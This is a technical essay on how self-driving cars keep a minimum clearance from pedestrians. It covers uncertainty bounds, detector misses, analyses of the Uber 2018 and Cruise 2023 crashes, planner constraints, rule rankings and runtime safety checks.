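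Predictions often have more than one likely outcome. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 10% chance of moving 1.5 m closer to the car's path and otherwise stays put. To keep violations of a 1 m minimum to 1%, the car needs a measured clearance of 2.5 m. Fitting a single bell curve to the two outcomes gives only 2.2 m, which shrinks to 0.7 m whenever she moves, so the car would break the rule 10% of the time. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* models the prediction as a mixture of several bell curves instead, which helps as long as the software gives the dangerous outcome a realistic probability.

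### Bounds from past errors

Conformal prediction sets the bound directly from past errors, without assuming a shape for their distribution. For a 99.9% bound, a developer might collect 1,999 past encounters that weren't used to train the software, and record how much the software overstated the clearance in each. The developer then sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes number 1,998, the second largest. If that error is 0.8 m, the car must keep a measured clearance of 1.8 m to allow for a true minimum of 1 m. With n encounters, the bound that holds with probability at least 1 − ε is the error ranked (n + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number, so a 99.9% bound needs at least 999 encounters.

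The next error then has at least a 99.9% chance of falling within the bound, provided the new encounter comes from the same conditions as the old ones. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee "distribution-free" because it holds for any shape of distribution. The paper's planner looks for the fastest trajectory that meets a confidence level obtained this way.

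The encounters have to be separate. A thousand images of the same man crossing the road contain much the same error, so they count for little more than one encounter.

The guarantee is also an average over all conditions. If 5% of encounters happen at night, a bound that fails in 0.1% of cases overall could fail in 0.01% of cases by day and 1.8% at night. A developer can calculate a separate bound for night driving, but this requires at least 999 encounters at night.

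Conditions also change after the developer has set the bound, for instance when the service expands to another city. *When Environments Shift* (2026) says that even mild mismatches between training and deployment can compromise safety. If one encounter in 100 is of a kind missing from the old data, and the bound fails in all of these, the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. The paper proposes wider bounds that allow for such a mismatch, and reports that they held in simulation under several kinds of change. They protect pedestrians only if the developer has allowed for a large enough mismatch, which is hard to judge for a street the car has never driven.

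### How small risks add up

A limit of 0.1% can apply to a moment, a plan, an encounter or a day's driving. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) limits the probability of colliding with any obstacle at each time step. If each step of a 30-step plan, like that of Hajieghrary and colleagues, has a 0.1% probability of breaking the rule, the probability of breaking it at least once during the plan can be anywhere from 0.1% to 3%.

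The chance of breaking the distance rule at some point in a plan is close to 0.1% if the software misplaces the pedestrian by the same amount throughout, because the car then breaks the rule at almost every step or at none. It is close to 3% if each step has a fresh error. A cautious developer can divide the 0.1% allowance for each step by 30, which raises the required measured clearance from 1.93 m to 2.20 m. The increase is this small only because extreme errors are so rare on a bell curve. Replanning complicates the calculation, because the car makes ten plans a second and each gets a new allowance.

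Even rare violations add up over a day. If a car passes 500 pedestrians a day and breaks the rule in 0.1% of encounters, it has a 39% chance of breaking it at least once that day. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would break it about 500 times a day. Few of these violations would injure anyone if the errors followed the bell curve, but a developer who quotes "99.9%" should say what it is a percentage of.

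A persistent measurement error is worse than a random one of the same size. If a knock to a sensor makes every clearance look 0.2 m wider than it is, the true clearance will be below 1 m in 0.8% of cases where the car measures 1.93 m. That is eight times the target rate, and the error continues until someone recalibrates the sensor.

### People the detector misses

Both methods use the difference between a pedestrian's estimated and true positions. A pedestrian the software misses has no estimated position, so the miss doesn't appear in the developer's record of position errors. A detector that missed one pedestrian in ten could therefore still have a small 99.9% error bound, because the bound would cover only the pedestrians it detected.

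Hüger (2026), in *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, examined missed pedestrians in front-camera images of traffic using YOLOv8n, the smallest version of a widely used object detector. In one group of images, which contained small or distant pedestrians, the detector missed 1,912 of 2,210 people (86.5%).

A production car should do far better, because Hüger selected hard images, and a car sees the same person in many successive images and usually has lidar or radar too. The extra images help less than they seem to, because whatever made the person hard to see in one, such as dark clothing, is often still there in the next.

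The result also does not show that small size caused the misses. The same detector did even worse on 200 randomly chosen images, missing 95.5% of people. The "small or distant" group included only images in which the detector had found a small figure, so it left out images in which the detector found nobody.

If a detector needs a certain number of pixels to recognise a person, it will recognise a child at a shorter distance than an adult, because the child appears smaller in the image. A child 1.1 m tall who is 23 m away, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, looks as tall to the camera as a 1.7 m adult 36 m away. This effect is hard to measure because the major driving datasets don't label age.

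Only two of Hüger's 1,000 images counted as night scenes, so they also provide almost no evidence about darkness. The main recommendation, that a developer should state how many cases of each kind a test contained, is sensible because it helps prevent readers from taking a good average as evidence about night driving. A developer needs about 3,000 separate night encounters without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the software misses fewer than one person in 1,000 at night.

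### Tempe, 2018: a class that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was controlling the SUV, with an operator in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the software detected the woman 5.6 s before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

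| Time before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle and "other" in turn | Along the left lane and standing still in turn |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Standing still, partly in the SUV's path |
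| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the class changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An object classed as "other" had no goal, so the software assumed that it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. Even if the software classed a pedestrian correctly, it could predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept that class long enough to observe her movement.

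The assumption that the car would predict her path correctly was wrong. The lanes were 4.1 m wide, so an SUV in the middle of its lane would have passed a bicycle in the middle of the next one with nearly 3 m to spare. The plan would have satisfied both the 1 m rule and the enlarged 1.93 m rule, because under either rule the car would have measured the distance to where it wrongly predicted she would be.

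The SUV still had room to stop 2.5 s before the impact, when the software classed the pedestrian as a bicycle in the left lane. It was roughly 47 m away from her and, with the base values, needed 43 m to stop. A second later the software planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. That plan suited a stationary object, but 0.3 s later it was no longer possible. The software then held back braking for another second, and the SUV hit her at 63 km/h.

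The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road while looking at her phone as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. If the software had kept the woman's earlier positions when it reclassified her, even the simple assumption that everyone keeps the same speed and direction would probably have been enough to predict in time that she would enter the SUV's path. Uber afterwards changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes.

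### San Francisco, 2023: a person no longer tracked

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the human driver of a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The most detailed technical account is a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the engineering consultancy Exponent and later filed with a California regulator.

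The car had tracked her correctly until the Nissan hit her. Within a second, it was classifying and tracking her only intermittently. It began to brake 0.25 s before contact because it detected something in the road, not because it recognised a person, and hit her at 30 km/h. One wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath. Less than a tenth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h.

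The prediction had failed before the first contact. The software had considered whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the self-driving car's path, but not whether they would collide with each other.

A different failure led to the dragging. After a collision, the software decided whether to stop or pull over based partly on the location of the impact, which it inferred from the last tracked positions. Just before contact, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car, classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over. A map error also contributed, because it kept the software from accepting the outermost lane, where the car already was, as a stopping place.

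The car dragged her because the software had misjudged her position. Exponent rejects the explanation that it had stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, because after a collision the software responded to every object other than a vehicle as it would to a pedestrian. But after contact the software was not tracking her at all, so a minimum-distance rule would not have applied to her. If the software had kept tracking her, even in the wrong place beside the car, a strict 1 m rule would have prevented the car from setting off.

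In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) argues that it was inappropriate for the robotaxi to "forget" a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away, and that it should have needed a remote operator's approval before moving. A developer could also program the car to assume that a pedestrian it can no longer detect is still at her last known position until its sensors confirm that the spot is empty. The car would sometimes wait for someone who had walked away, but that delay is acceptable after a collision.

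Koopman and Exponent also differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculates that a brake command 0.78 s before contact, just as she landed in the lane 6.55 m ahead, would have prevented the collision. Koopman takes this as proof that it was physically possible to stop in time. However, a command at that moment leaves the software no time to recognise what has happened, and with the base values the car would still have hit her at about 22 km/h.

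The argument for braking earlier is much stronger. The Nissan hit her 2.9 s before the self-driving car did. At that moment the self-driving car was about 23 m from where it later struck her, and with the base values it could have stopped in 9 m. Exponent concludes that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the car had reacted to the first impact. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures.

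California suspended Cruise's permit to operate driverless cars three weeks later, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and said the updated software would have kept the car stationary after the first stop.

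The update changed what the car does after a collision, but not how it predicts or tracks people before one. NHTSA had been investigating more broadly whether Cruise's vehicles were cautious enough around pedestrians. It closed that investigation without settling the question, citing the recall and Cruise having stopped operating (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

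## Building the limit into the planner

Once a developer has chosen a limit and allowed for sensor errors, the planner has to apply it to every trajectory it considers. Suppose a woman is standing at the edge of the road, loading a van, and a solid line separates the two directions of traffic. If the car moves over as far as it can without crossing the line, it passes her with 0.7 m of clearance instead of the required 1 m. To keep the full metre, the car must either cross the line by 0.3 m or wait until she has finished.

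### Rejecting candidate trajectories

Many planners generate a set of possible trajectories, discard those that break a hard constraint and follow the best-scoring one that remains. *RACP* (2024) describes a planner of this kind, whose candidates include holding speed, accelerating, changing lane and edging sideways. With the 1 m rule, the procedure is as follows.

1. The planner generates the candidates. One of the planners that Hajieghrary and colleagues used for comparison combines three sideways positions with five speed profiles, which gives 15.
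2. It predicts where the woman will be 0.1 s from now, 0.2 s from now and so on, up to 3 s.
3. It measures the clearance at each of these moments. The times have to match, so the planner in *Safe planning and control under uncertainty for self-driving* (2020) compares the car's position at 0.1 s with everyone else's predicted position at 0.1 s.
4. It discards every candidate whose clearance falls below 1 m at any of these moments.
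5. It scores the remaining candidates on progress and comfort and picks the cheapest.
6. The car drives the first 0.1 s of that trajectory, and the planner starts again.

The table applies this to the woman at the van, with the solid line as a second hard constraint.

| Candidate | Smallest clearance | Crosses the line | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the middle of the lane at 30 km/h | 0.4 m | No | Rejected |
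| Move over to the line at 30 km/h | 0.7 m | No | Rejected |
| Move over to the line at 10 km/h | 0.7 m | No | Rejected |
| Cross the line by 0.3 m at 30 km/h | 1.0 m | Yes | Rejected |
| Stop behind her and wait | 5 m | No | Accepted |

The planner rejects the pass at 10 km/h as well as the one at 30 km/h, although the slower pass is much less dangerous. It can also choose only from its own list, so if the three sideways positions are 1 m apart, the list may not include the 0.6 m shift that would give the pedestrian the full metre.

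### Constrained optimisation

An optimiser adjusts the trajectory itself instead of choosing from a list. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a planner can directly enforce any rule that a developer can write as an inequality, such as a minimum distance. For the 1 m rule, the problem is to

minimise J(x, u)

subject to

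xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ)

d(xₖ, pₖ) ≥ 1 m, for k = 1, 2, …, 30

Here xₖ is the car's position, heading and speed at step k, uₖ is its steering and acceleration, and pₖ is the woman's predicted position. J adds up the penalties for delay, discomfort and straying from the route. The equation for xₖ₊₁ describes how the car moves, so the optimiser can only choose trajectories the car can drive. The last line applies the clearance rule at 30 moments.

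Ferranti, Ferreira de Brito and colleagues (2019), in *SafeVRU*, built such a planner for a converted Toyota Prius. They cover the car with discs of radius r and represent each pedestrian as an ellipse, which grows with the uncertainty about where she will be. If a and b are half the length and half the width of the ellipse, and Δx and Δy are the distances from its centre to the centre of a disc, measured along those two directions, the constraint is

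Δx²/(a + r)² + Δy²/(b + r)² > 1

A developer could add the 1 m rule by increasing a and b by 1 m each. The planner looks 3 s ahead and solves a problem with about 200 variables and 250 constraints. It steered the real car around a pedestrian dummy at a target speed of 11 km/h, but Ferranti and colleagues tested moving pedestrians only in simulation.

Each additional pedestrian adds constraints at every step, and the optimiser has only a fraction of a second to solve the problem. Hajieghrary and colleagues include collision constraints for only three other road users at a time. In a crowd, the software could track a fourth pedestrian but plan the car's path without a collision constraint for that person.

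### What a soft cost permits

A soft constraint lets the planner pass closer than the minimum distance but adds a penalty of w × s², where s is the shortfall in metres and w is a weight. If the minimum is 1 m and the weight is 50, passing a pedestrian at 0.7 m adds a penalty of 50 × 0.3² = 4.5. If the penalty for waiting is 5, the planner passes because that has the lower penalty.

| Weight | Cost of passing at 0.7 m | If waiting costs 5 | If waiting costs 10 |
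|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 | Squeezes past | Squeezes past |
| 100 | 9 | Waits | Squeezes past |
| 200 | 18 | Waits | Waits |

A higher weight only lengthens the expected wait at which the planner gives up the margin. If the penalty for waiting is 0.5 per second, a planner with a weight of 100 gives up the margin when it expects to wait more than 18 s, and one with a weight of 200 does so at 36 s. With a weight of 50, even touching the pedestrian adds a penalty of only 50, the same as waiting for 100 s. A planner that counts only the waiting time within its own 3 s plan may instead stay behind the van indefinitely, because its penalty for waiting never exceeds 1.5.

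The shape of the penalty matters as well as the weight. Suppose each metre closer to the woman lowers the planner's comfort and progress penalties by 10. With a squared penalty, w × s², the total is lowest at a shortfall of 10/(2w) metres, which is 10 cm for a weight of 50, 5 cm for 100 and 5 mm for 1,000, but never zero. With a penalty of w × s, the shortfall disappears once the weight exceeds 10. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that when a rule restricts the plan in this way, no finite weight on a squared penalty makes the planner obey it exactly.

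Their earlier planner nevertheless uses squared penalties, because the optimiser failed less often with them. Switching to unsquared penalties would not solve the problem of choosing the weights. In simulated drives, they found no single set of weights that reproduced the intended priorities throughout a drive, and a set that worked at one moment had typically stopped working by the next moment they sampled.

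### When no plan meets every constraint

If someone steps out too close to the car, every plan may break the 1 m rule. This can also happen when there is no danger, such as when a pedestrian walks past 0.5 m from the bumper of a car waiting at a red light. Both driving off and standing still would then break the rule. A developer has to write an exception for this, such as always allowing a stationary car to stay where it is.

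Stopping is the simplest fallback, but the developer still has to specify how hard the car brakes. Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner brakes gently when the optimiser fails, which happened on 0.58% of steps. Gentle braking is suitable if the optimiser only ran out of time, but it can be too weak if the optimiser failed because someone stepped out ahead. If that person is 10 m away, a car travelling at 30 km/h could just stop in time with the base values, but would hit them at 24 km/h if it braked at 2 m/s².

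An unfinished calculation can also produce a plan that looks acceptable but isn't. When Hajieghrary and colleagues stopped the optimiser after 90 ms, about 12% of its plans were unfinished. The errors were usually under a millimetre, but the worst plan placed the car 15.5 m from where the planned steering and acceleration would take it. Any clearance measured along a plan with an error that large is meaningless. They corrected the next position before the simulated car moved, which made the step physically possible but didn't by itself restore the clearance.

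Another approach is to relax rules in a set order. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) sorts the rules into groups by importance. In its example, avoiding collisions comes first, lane keeping and the speed limit share second place, and comfort comes last. The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If it can't, it relaxes comfort alone, then lane keeping and the speed limit, then all three, and only then collision avoidance. A relaxed rule becomes a penalty, so the planner still keeps the violation small.

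In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, who worked at the self-driving car company nuTonomy, define a rulebook as a ranked set of rules, each of which gives every possible outcome a violation score. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie. There is always a least bad outcome, even if every outcome breaks a rule, so no planning problem is treated as impossible.

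For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest using the kinetic energy transferred to the person as the score. With this score, a car that can't avoid hitting someone brakes as hard as possible, because halving the impact speed cuts the energy by about three-quarters. Read literally, RSS doesn't require a car with priority to do this.

Strict ranking takes more computing time. A planner with four levels of priority must solve five problems in sequence, one for each level and one for performance. If each took 28 ms, the median for Hajieghrary and colleagues' planner, the five would take 140 ms, longer than the 100 ms that planner has between plans.

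### Pedestrian clearance against a solid line

The woman at the van shows how much depends on the ranking. Each plan breaks one rule.

| Plan | Clearance shortfall | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass inside the lane | 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0.3 m | 0 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 10 s |

The ranking then determines the choice.

| Ranking, most important first | Choice |
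|---|---|
| Clearance, line, delay | Wait |
| Line, clearance, delay | Wait |
| Clearance, delay, line | Cross the line |
| Line, delay, clearance | Pass at 0.7 m |

If avoiding delay ranks last, the car waits, whichever of the other two rules ranks higher. A developer who debates only whether pedestrian clearance should outrank road markings can therefore overlook the more important decision of where to rank delay. The order of clearance and road markings matters when waiting is no longer acceptable or the car is too close to stop.

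Censi and colleagues tested this conflict on nuTonomy's research platform with a parked vehicle as the obstacle. They ranked getting stuck as worse than breaking either of the other rules. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When they reversed the order, it stayed in its lane and passed too close. Ranking getting stuck as worse than passing too close makes sense for a parked vehicle, which may not move for hours. If a developer applied the same ranking to pedestrians, the car would squeeze past people it should wait for.

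Crossing the line is also safe only if nobody is coming the other way, so a rule against collisions belongs at the top of any such ranking. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) puts collision avoidance above the rule against crossing solid lines, which it puts above the rule against crossing dashed ones. Its planner crosses a dashed line to overtake in one scenario and a solid line to pass on the hard shoulder in another.

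Strict ranking can also be too rigid. If one plan leaves the pedestrian 0.99 m and stays in the lane, and another leaves 1 m but drives 1.5 m over the line, a planner that ranks clearance first takes the second plan to gain 1 cm. A developer can avoid this by ignoring very small violations, or by giving some rules equal rank and weighing them against each other. According to *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026), the rulebook format covers both, since a weighted sum is a rulebook in which all rules have the same rank.

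The ranking can vary with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above road markings. When the planner in *RAD-LAD* (2026) detects a blockage, it reduces its penalties for leaving the driving area or driving in the wrong direction. Loosening the rules about road markings is a sensible solution to the van problem, as long as the software checks for oncoming traffic and does not loosen the clearance rule.

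### Gaps between the checks

A planner can satisfy the 1 m rule at every moment it checks and still break it in between. At 50 km/h, a planner that checks every 0.5 s tests the car at positions 6.9 m apart. If the car is 4.7 m long, 2.2 m of road lies between one tested outline and the next, and a planner that tests only for contact can drive over a pedestrian standing there.

The 1 m rule extends each tested outline by a metre at both ends. At 50 km/h, this leaves a gap of 0.2 m, too narrow for a person. At 60 km/h, the tested positions are 8.3 m apart and the gap is 1.6 m, so the planner can miss her again. The rule can also fail at 50 km/h if she is beside the car's path and level with the middle of the gap. The car can then pass 36 cm from her, even though she is at least 1 m from it at every tested position.

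With a check every 0.1 s, the car moves only 1.4 m between checks, so the tested outlines overlap, but the method is still an approximation. *Motion Planning and Control for Multi Vehicle Autonomous Racing at High Speeds* (2022) describes a planner for racing cars that also tests a finite number of points instead of the whole curve. At racing speeds, the same interval puts those points much further apart. *An Autonomous Driving Framework for Long-term Decision-making and Short-term Trajectory Planning* (2020) gives the exact requirement, which is that the distance must never fall below the limit.

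To keep the minimum distance between checks as well as at them, a developer can test the whole area the car sweeps between checks or add a margin to the minimum. A margin of half the distance the car and the pedestrian could close between two checks is enough, because the clearance cannot fall further than that below the lower of the two readings. For a car at 50 km/h and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, this margin is 0.77 m with checks every 0.1 s and 3.9 m with checks every 0.5 s.

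### Errors in the car's outline

Measuring from the vehicle's centre causes a different error. Suppose a developer represents a car 4.7 m long and 1.9 m wide as a single disc centred on the car, with a radius of half its width. The disc matches the car's width, but the front bumper extends 1.4 m beyond it. A point 1 m in front of the disc would therefore satisfy a 1 m minimum distance, even though it is 0.4 m behind the front bumper.

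Xiao and colleagues avoid this by covering the whole rectangle with a row of equal discs. With z discs, a car of length l and width w needs a radius of

r = √((w/2)² + (l/(2z))²)

| Discs | Radius | Extra room at the side | Extra room in front | Constraints per pedestrian over 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.53 m | 1.58 m | 0.18 m | 30 |
| 2 | 1.51 m | 0.56 m | 0.34 m | 60 |
| 3 | 1.23 m | 0.28 m | 0.45 m | 90 |
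| 4 | 1.12 m | 0.17 m | 0.53 m | 120 |

If a single disc covers the car, a 1 m rule can require almost 2.6 m of clearance at the side, which would keep the car out of many streets. Using three discs reduces this to at most 1.28 m but triples the number of constraints.

The shape used to model the pedestrian can also introduce an error. Ferranti and colleagues call their ellipse formula an approximation, and it slightly underestimates the clearance needed when the ellipse is long and thin. For example, an ellipse 4 m long and 1 m wide can overlap a disc of 1 m radius by about 10 cm without the formula detecting it.

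### Driving exactly at the limit

An optimiser selects the plan that scores best among those that meet the constraints. Moving further from a pedestrian usually reduces comfort or progress, so when the rule affects the plan, the best-scoring plan tends to leave exactly 1 m. The distance the developer intended as a minimum therefore becomes the usual distance.

A human driver who would never pass closer than 1 m may often leave 1.5 m when there is room. At 30 km/h, that extra half metre cuts the worst-case impact speed from 26 to 19 km/h. A fleet that drives at its limit could therefore obey a stricter minimum than most drivers do and still give pedestrians less room on average. Driving at the limit also leaves no margin for measurement errors.

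Ferranti and colleagues add a soft penalty outside the hard limit to discourage this. The penalty is proportional to 1/(1 − c)², where c is the left-hand side of their constraint. If the pedestrian's ellipse is a circle, this factor is 22.7 when the centres of the car's disc and the circle are 10% further apart than the limit, 0.64 when they are 50% further apart, and 0.11 at twice the limit. The penalty encourages the car to leave the pedestrian plenty of room on an empty road, but still lets it use the space up to the limit in a narrow street.

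The planner can also make the permitted speed depend on the clearance. A patent application, *Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle Using a Proximity Rule* (2022), describes a planner that lowers its maximum speed as the car gets closer to an obstacle, and can set a different limit for a pedestrian than for a vehicle. The application doesn't show that any car drives this way, but the idea fits the 24 km/h limit on impact speed, which allows 28 km/h at 1 m of clearance and 42 km/h at 2 m. The optimiser will still choose plans at the limit, but any close pass will have to be slow. The planner in the application can relax the speed limit in exchange for a penalty, so the penalty would need a high enough weight for the limit to hold.

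### Freezing in crowds

A wider margin seems safer for the pedestrian, but it can leave the car unable to move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Suppose a car is waiting at a crossing without signals, and people arrive at random and walk across at 1.5 m/s. The car may set off only if nobody will come within the required clearance while it accelerates across at 2 m/s². If it needs τ seconds without anyone entering its path or the margin on either side, and λ people arrive per second, the average wait is

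(e^(λτ) − 1)/λ − τ

The value of τ is 4.3 s for a clearance of 0.5 m, 5.2 s for 1 m and 6.9 s for 2 m.

| One person every | Wait with 0.5 m | Wait with 1 m | Wait with 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
| 4 s | 3 s | 5 s | 11 s |
| 2 s | 11 s | 20 s | 54 s |
| 1 s | 70 s | 3 minutes | 16 minutes |

Doubling the clearance from 1 m to 2 m delays the car by about a second on a quiet street but by 13 minutes at a busy crossing. A developer who tests the margin only on quiet streets won't notice the longer delay.

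The calculation assumes that people ignore the car, but some slow down or wave it through, and human drivers encourage this by creeping forward. A planner can't make use of this if it predicts people's paths without accounting for how they will react to the car. Cautious predictions make freezing worse, because the area a pedestrian might reach grows with time. Someone who could walk in any direction at 1.5 m/s might be anywhere in a circle 9 m across after 3 s, which is wider than many streets. This is one reason Ferranti and colleagues don't plan more than 3 s ahead.

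### Braking and swerving to protect the margin

A strict margin can also make the car brake hard when nobody is about to be hit. If the margin is a hard constraint of 1 m and a pedestrian drifts towards the road, reducing the predicted clearance to 0.9 m, the planner treats the missing 10 cm like a collision. The car then brakes fully if only that would restore the margin.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 km/h with another car one second behind, whose driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the self-driving car also brakes at 6 m/s², the second car hits it at 25 km/h. If the self-driving car brakes at only 3 m/s², the second car stops in time. The risk of being hit from behind is usually worth taking when a pedestrian is in the path, but not to gain 10 cm of clearance. A planner can reserve full braking for predicted contact and slow gently when the clearance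 is slightly too small.

Hesitation can also be risky. *ScenicRules* notes that ambiguous behaviour in dense traffic can confuse other road users, and suggests giving more weight in such traffic to rules that make the car predictable.

Swerving can move the danger to someone else. In another experiment, Censi and colleagues fed the planner data in which two vehicles appeared 12 m ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards the car. When the planner treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because this gave it more distance to slow down. When the planner ranked collisions that were the car's own fault as worse, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle in front.

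The dilemma was partly artificial because Censi and colleagues limited the car's braking to 3.5 m/s². At 6 m/s², the car would have stopped from 34 km/h in 7.5 m and hit neither vehicle, assuming, as their calculation did, that the brakes responded at once. It is worth checking whether a braking limit has ruled out the better option before a developer decides whom the car should swerve towards.

### How operators set the balance

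In ordinary driving, people break many of the margins that developers write down. In the 150 traffic scenes that Hajieghrary and colleagues used, the recorded human drivers broke a general rule on sideways clearance about 45% of the time. The catalogue lists this rule separately from its rules for pedestrians and cyclists. A car that treated the general rule as a hard constraint would often have been unable to drive where people drove.

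Operators therefore have a commercial reason to reduce margins, but they seldom publish the values they use, so the evidence is indirect. Censi and colleagues suggest learning the minimum clearance from driving data, so that a car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that this can't compromise safety as long as the safety rules stay at the top of the ranking, but that depends on what those rules cover. If the top rule forbids only contact, and local drivers habitually pass pedestrians at 40 cm, the car could learn to pass that closely at full speed without breaking the rule.

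Cruise made its software more cautious after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023. The updated software keeps the car where it is after such a collision. This can block a lane, but it avoids moving a car that may have someone underneath it. The update doesn't show whether Cruise also changed the distance its cars kept from pedestrians in normal driving.

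## Checking each plan before it is driven

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 15 m ahead. The clearance is fifteen times the 1 m limit, but with the base values the car needs 23 m to stop, so it hits her at about 35 km/h. Swerving would not help. By the time the car starts to turn, it has 0.58 s left, and even if the tyres can push it sideways at 6 m/s², it moves only about 1 m, when it needs to move 1.25 m to miss her if she is in the middle of its path.

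A planner that looked only 1 s ahead could approve holding speed here, because the car would keep the 1 m rule at every moment checked. At the end of that second, the car would be 1.1 m from the pedestrian and still travelling at 50 km/h. Looking 3 s ahead would reveal the conflict, but only if the software predicts that she will be in the way.

Roboticists say a car is in an inevitable collision state when it will hit someone whatever it does next. For a person standing in the path of a car at 50 km/h, every distance between 1 m and 23 m satisfies the clearance rule but is too short to stop in. A runtime check therefore has to keep the car out of such states by testing whether a safe action will still exist after the planned one. With a new plan every 0.1 s, the car moves 1.4 m between plans. At 24 m it can still stop, but holding its speed until the next plan would leave only 22.6 m, so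 the check has to reject a plan to do that. At 25 m the check can accept the same plan, because 23.6 m would remain.

If every accepted action leaves the car room to stop, stopping is always an acceptable action in the next cycle. RSS applies this reasoning through its minimum distances. Developers can also use one of the following methods.

| Method | Inputs | Computation | Output | Typical failure |
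|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored braking manoeuvre | Positions, speeds and braking limits of the car and others | Whether the car's braking path overlaps with anyone else's | Permitted combinations of steering and braking | The brakes deliver less than the stored manoeuvre assumes |
| Reachable set | Her position and top speed, and the plan | Everywhere she could be at each moment | Accept or reject | She moves faster than assumed, or the set is so large that the car cannot drive |
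| Control barrier function | The car's state and the planner's command | How fast the remaining safety margin may shrink | The nearest permitted command | No permitted command exists |
| Shield | A simplified model of the street, solved in advance | Which actions avoid every losing state | The planner's action or a replacement | The street differs from the model |

### A braking manoeuvre kept in reserve

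The chipmaker NVIDIA designed its Safety Force Field as a layer that works with any driving software. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) starts from a "safety procedure", which for a car means braking at least as hard as a set schedule requires while following the lane or holding the current curve. The software calculates the space that the car and every other road user would occupy at each moment of their safety procedures. It then checks for overlaps, where two of them would be in the same place at the same time. The car must start its safety procedure, or do something at least as good, before an overlap occurs.

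The software calculates how each combination of steering and braking would change the overlap, and counts a combination as "at least as good" if it reduces the overlap at least as much as the safety procedure would. One way to measure the overlap is the time between first contact and the moment the car would have come to rest. This time is about 1.6 s in the 15 m example and rises with impact speed. The output is a map of permitted and forbidden commands, with steering on one axis and braking on the other. Braking according to the safety procedure is always permitted.

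Nistér and colleagues concede that a car relying on the check alone would give an uncomfortable ride, because the check allows it to wait until the last moment to brake. The check is meant to limit a planner that normally brakes earlier.

The Safety Force Field requires the car to brake even when a collision is certain, which RSS, read literally, does not. Nistér and colleagues describe a pedestrian who steps out, perhaps against a red light, too suddenly for the car to avoid her. The car must still brake, regardless of who had priority. In the 15 m example, braking means the car hits her at 35 km/h instead of 50 km/h. The researchers keep traffic rules out of this layer so that a misread traffic light cannot switch off collision avoidance.

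The proof that nobody collides assumes that everyone follows their safety procedures. A pedestrian may not have noticed the car, so her "procedure" can be defined as running in any direction as fast as she can. The protection then depends on the top speed the developer assumes for her.

### Everywhere the pedestrian could be

A reachable set contains every position a pedestrian could occupy at a given moment, like the area Gamerdinger and colleagues draw around each one. The simplest version is a circle whose radius grows at the pedestrian's top speed. The check compares the car's outline with this circle at each moment of the plan and rejects the plan if they ever touch. The developer also has to enlarge the circle to account for the width of the pedestrian's body and errors in the measured position.

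The circle becomes too wide for most streets over a whole 3 s plan, so the check covers only the part the car will drive before the next plan, followed by an emergency stop. The table shows how far a pedestrian can move while the car stops, calculated with the base values.

| Car's speed | Time to stop | Walking at 1.5 m/s | Fast walk at 2.8 m/s | Child running at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 1.0 s | 1.4 m | 2.7 m | 2.9 m |
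| 30 km/h | 1.9 s | 2.8 m | 5.3 m | 5.7 m |
| 50 km/h | 2.8 s | 4.2 m | 7.9 m | 8.4 m |

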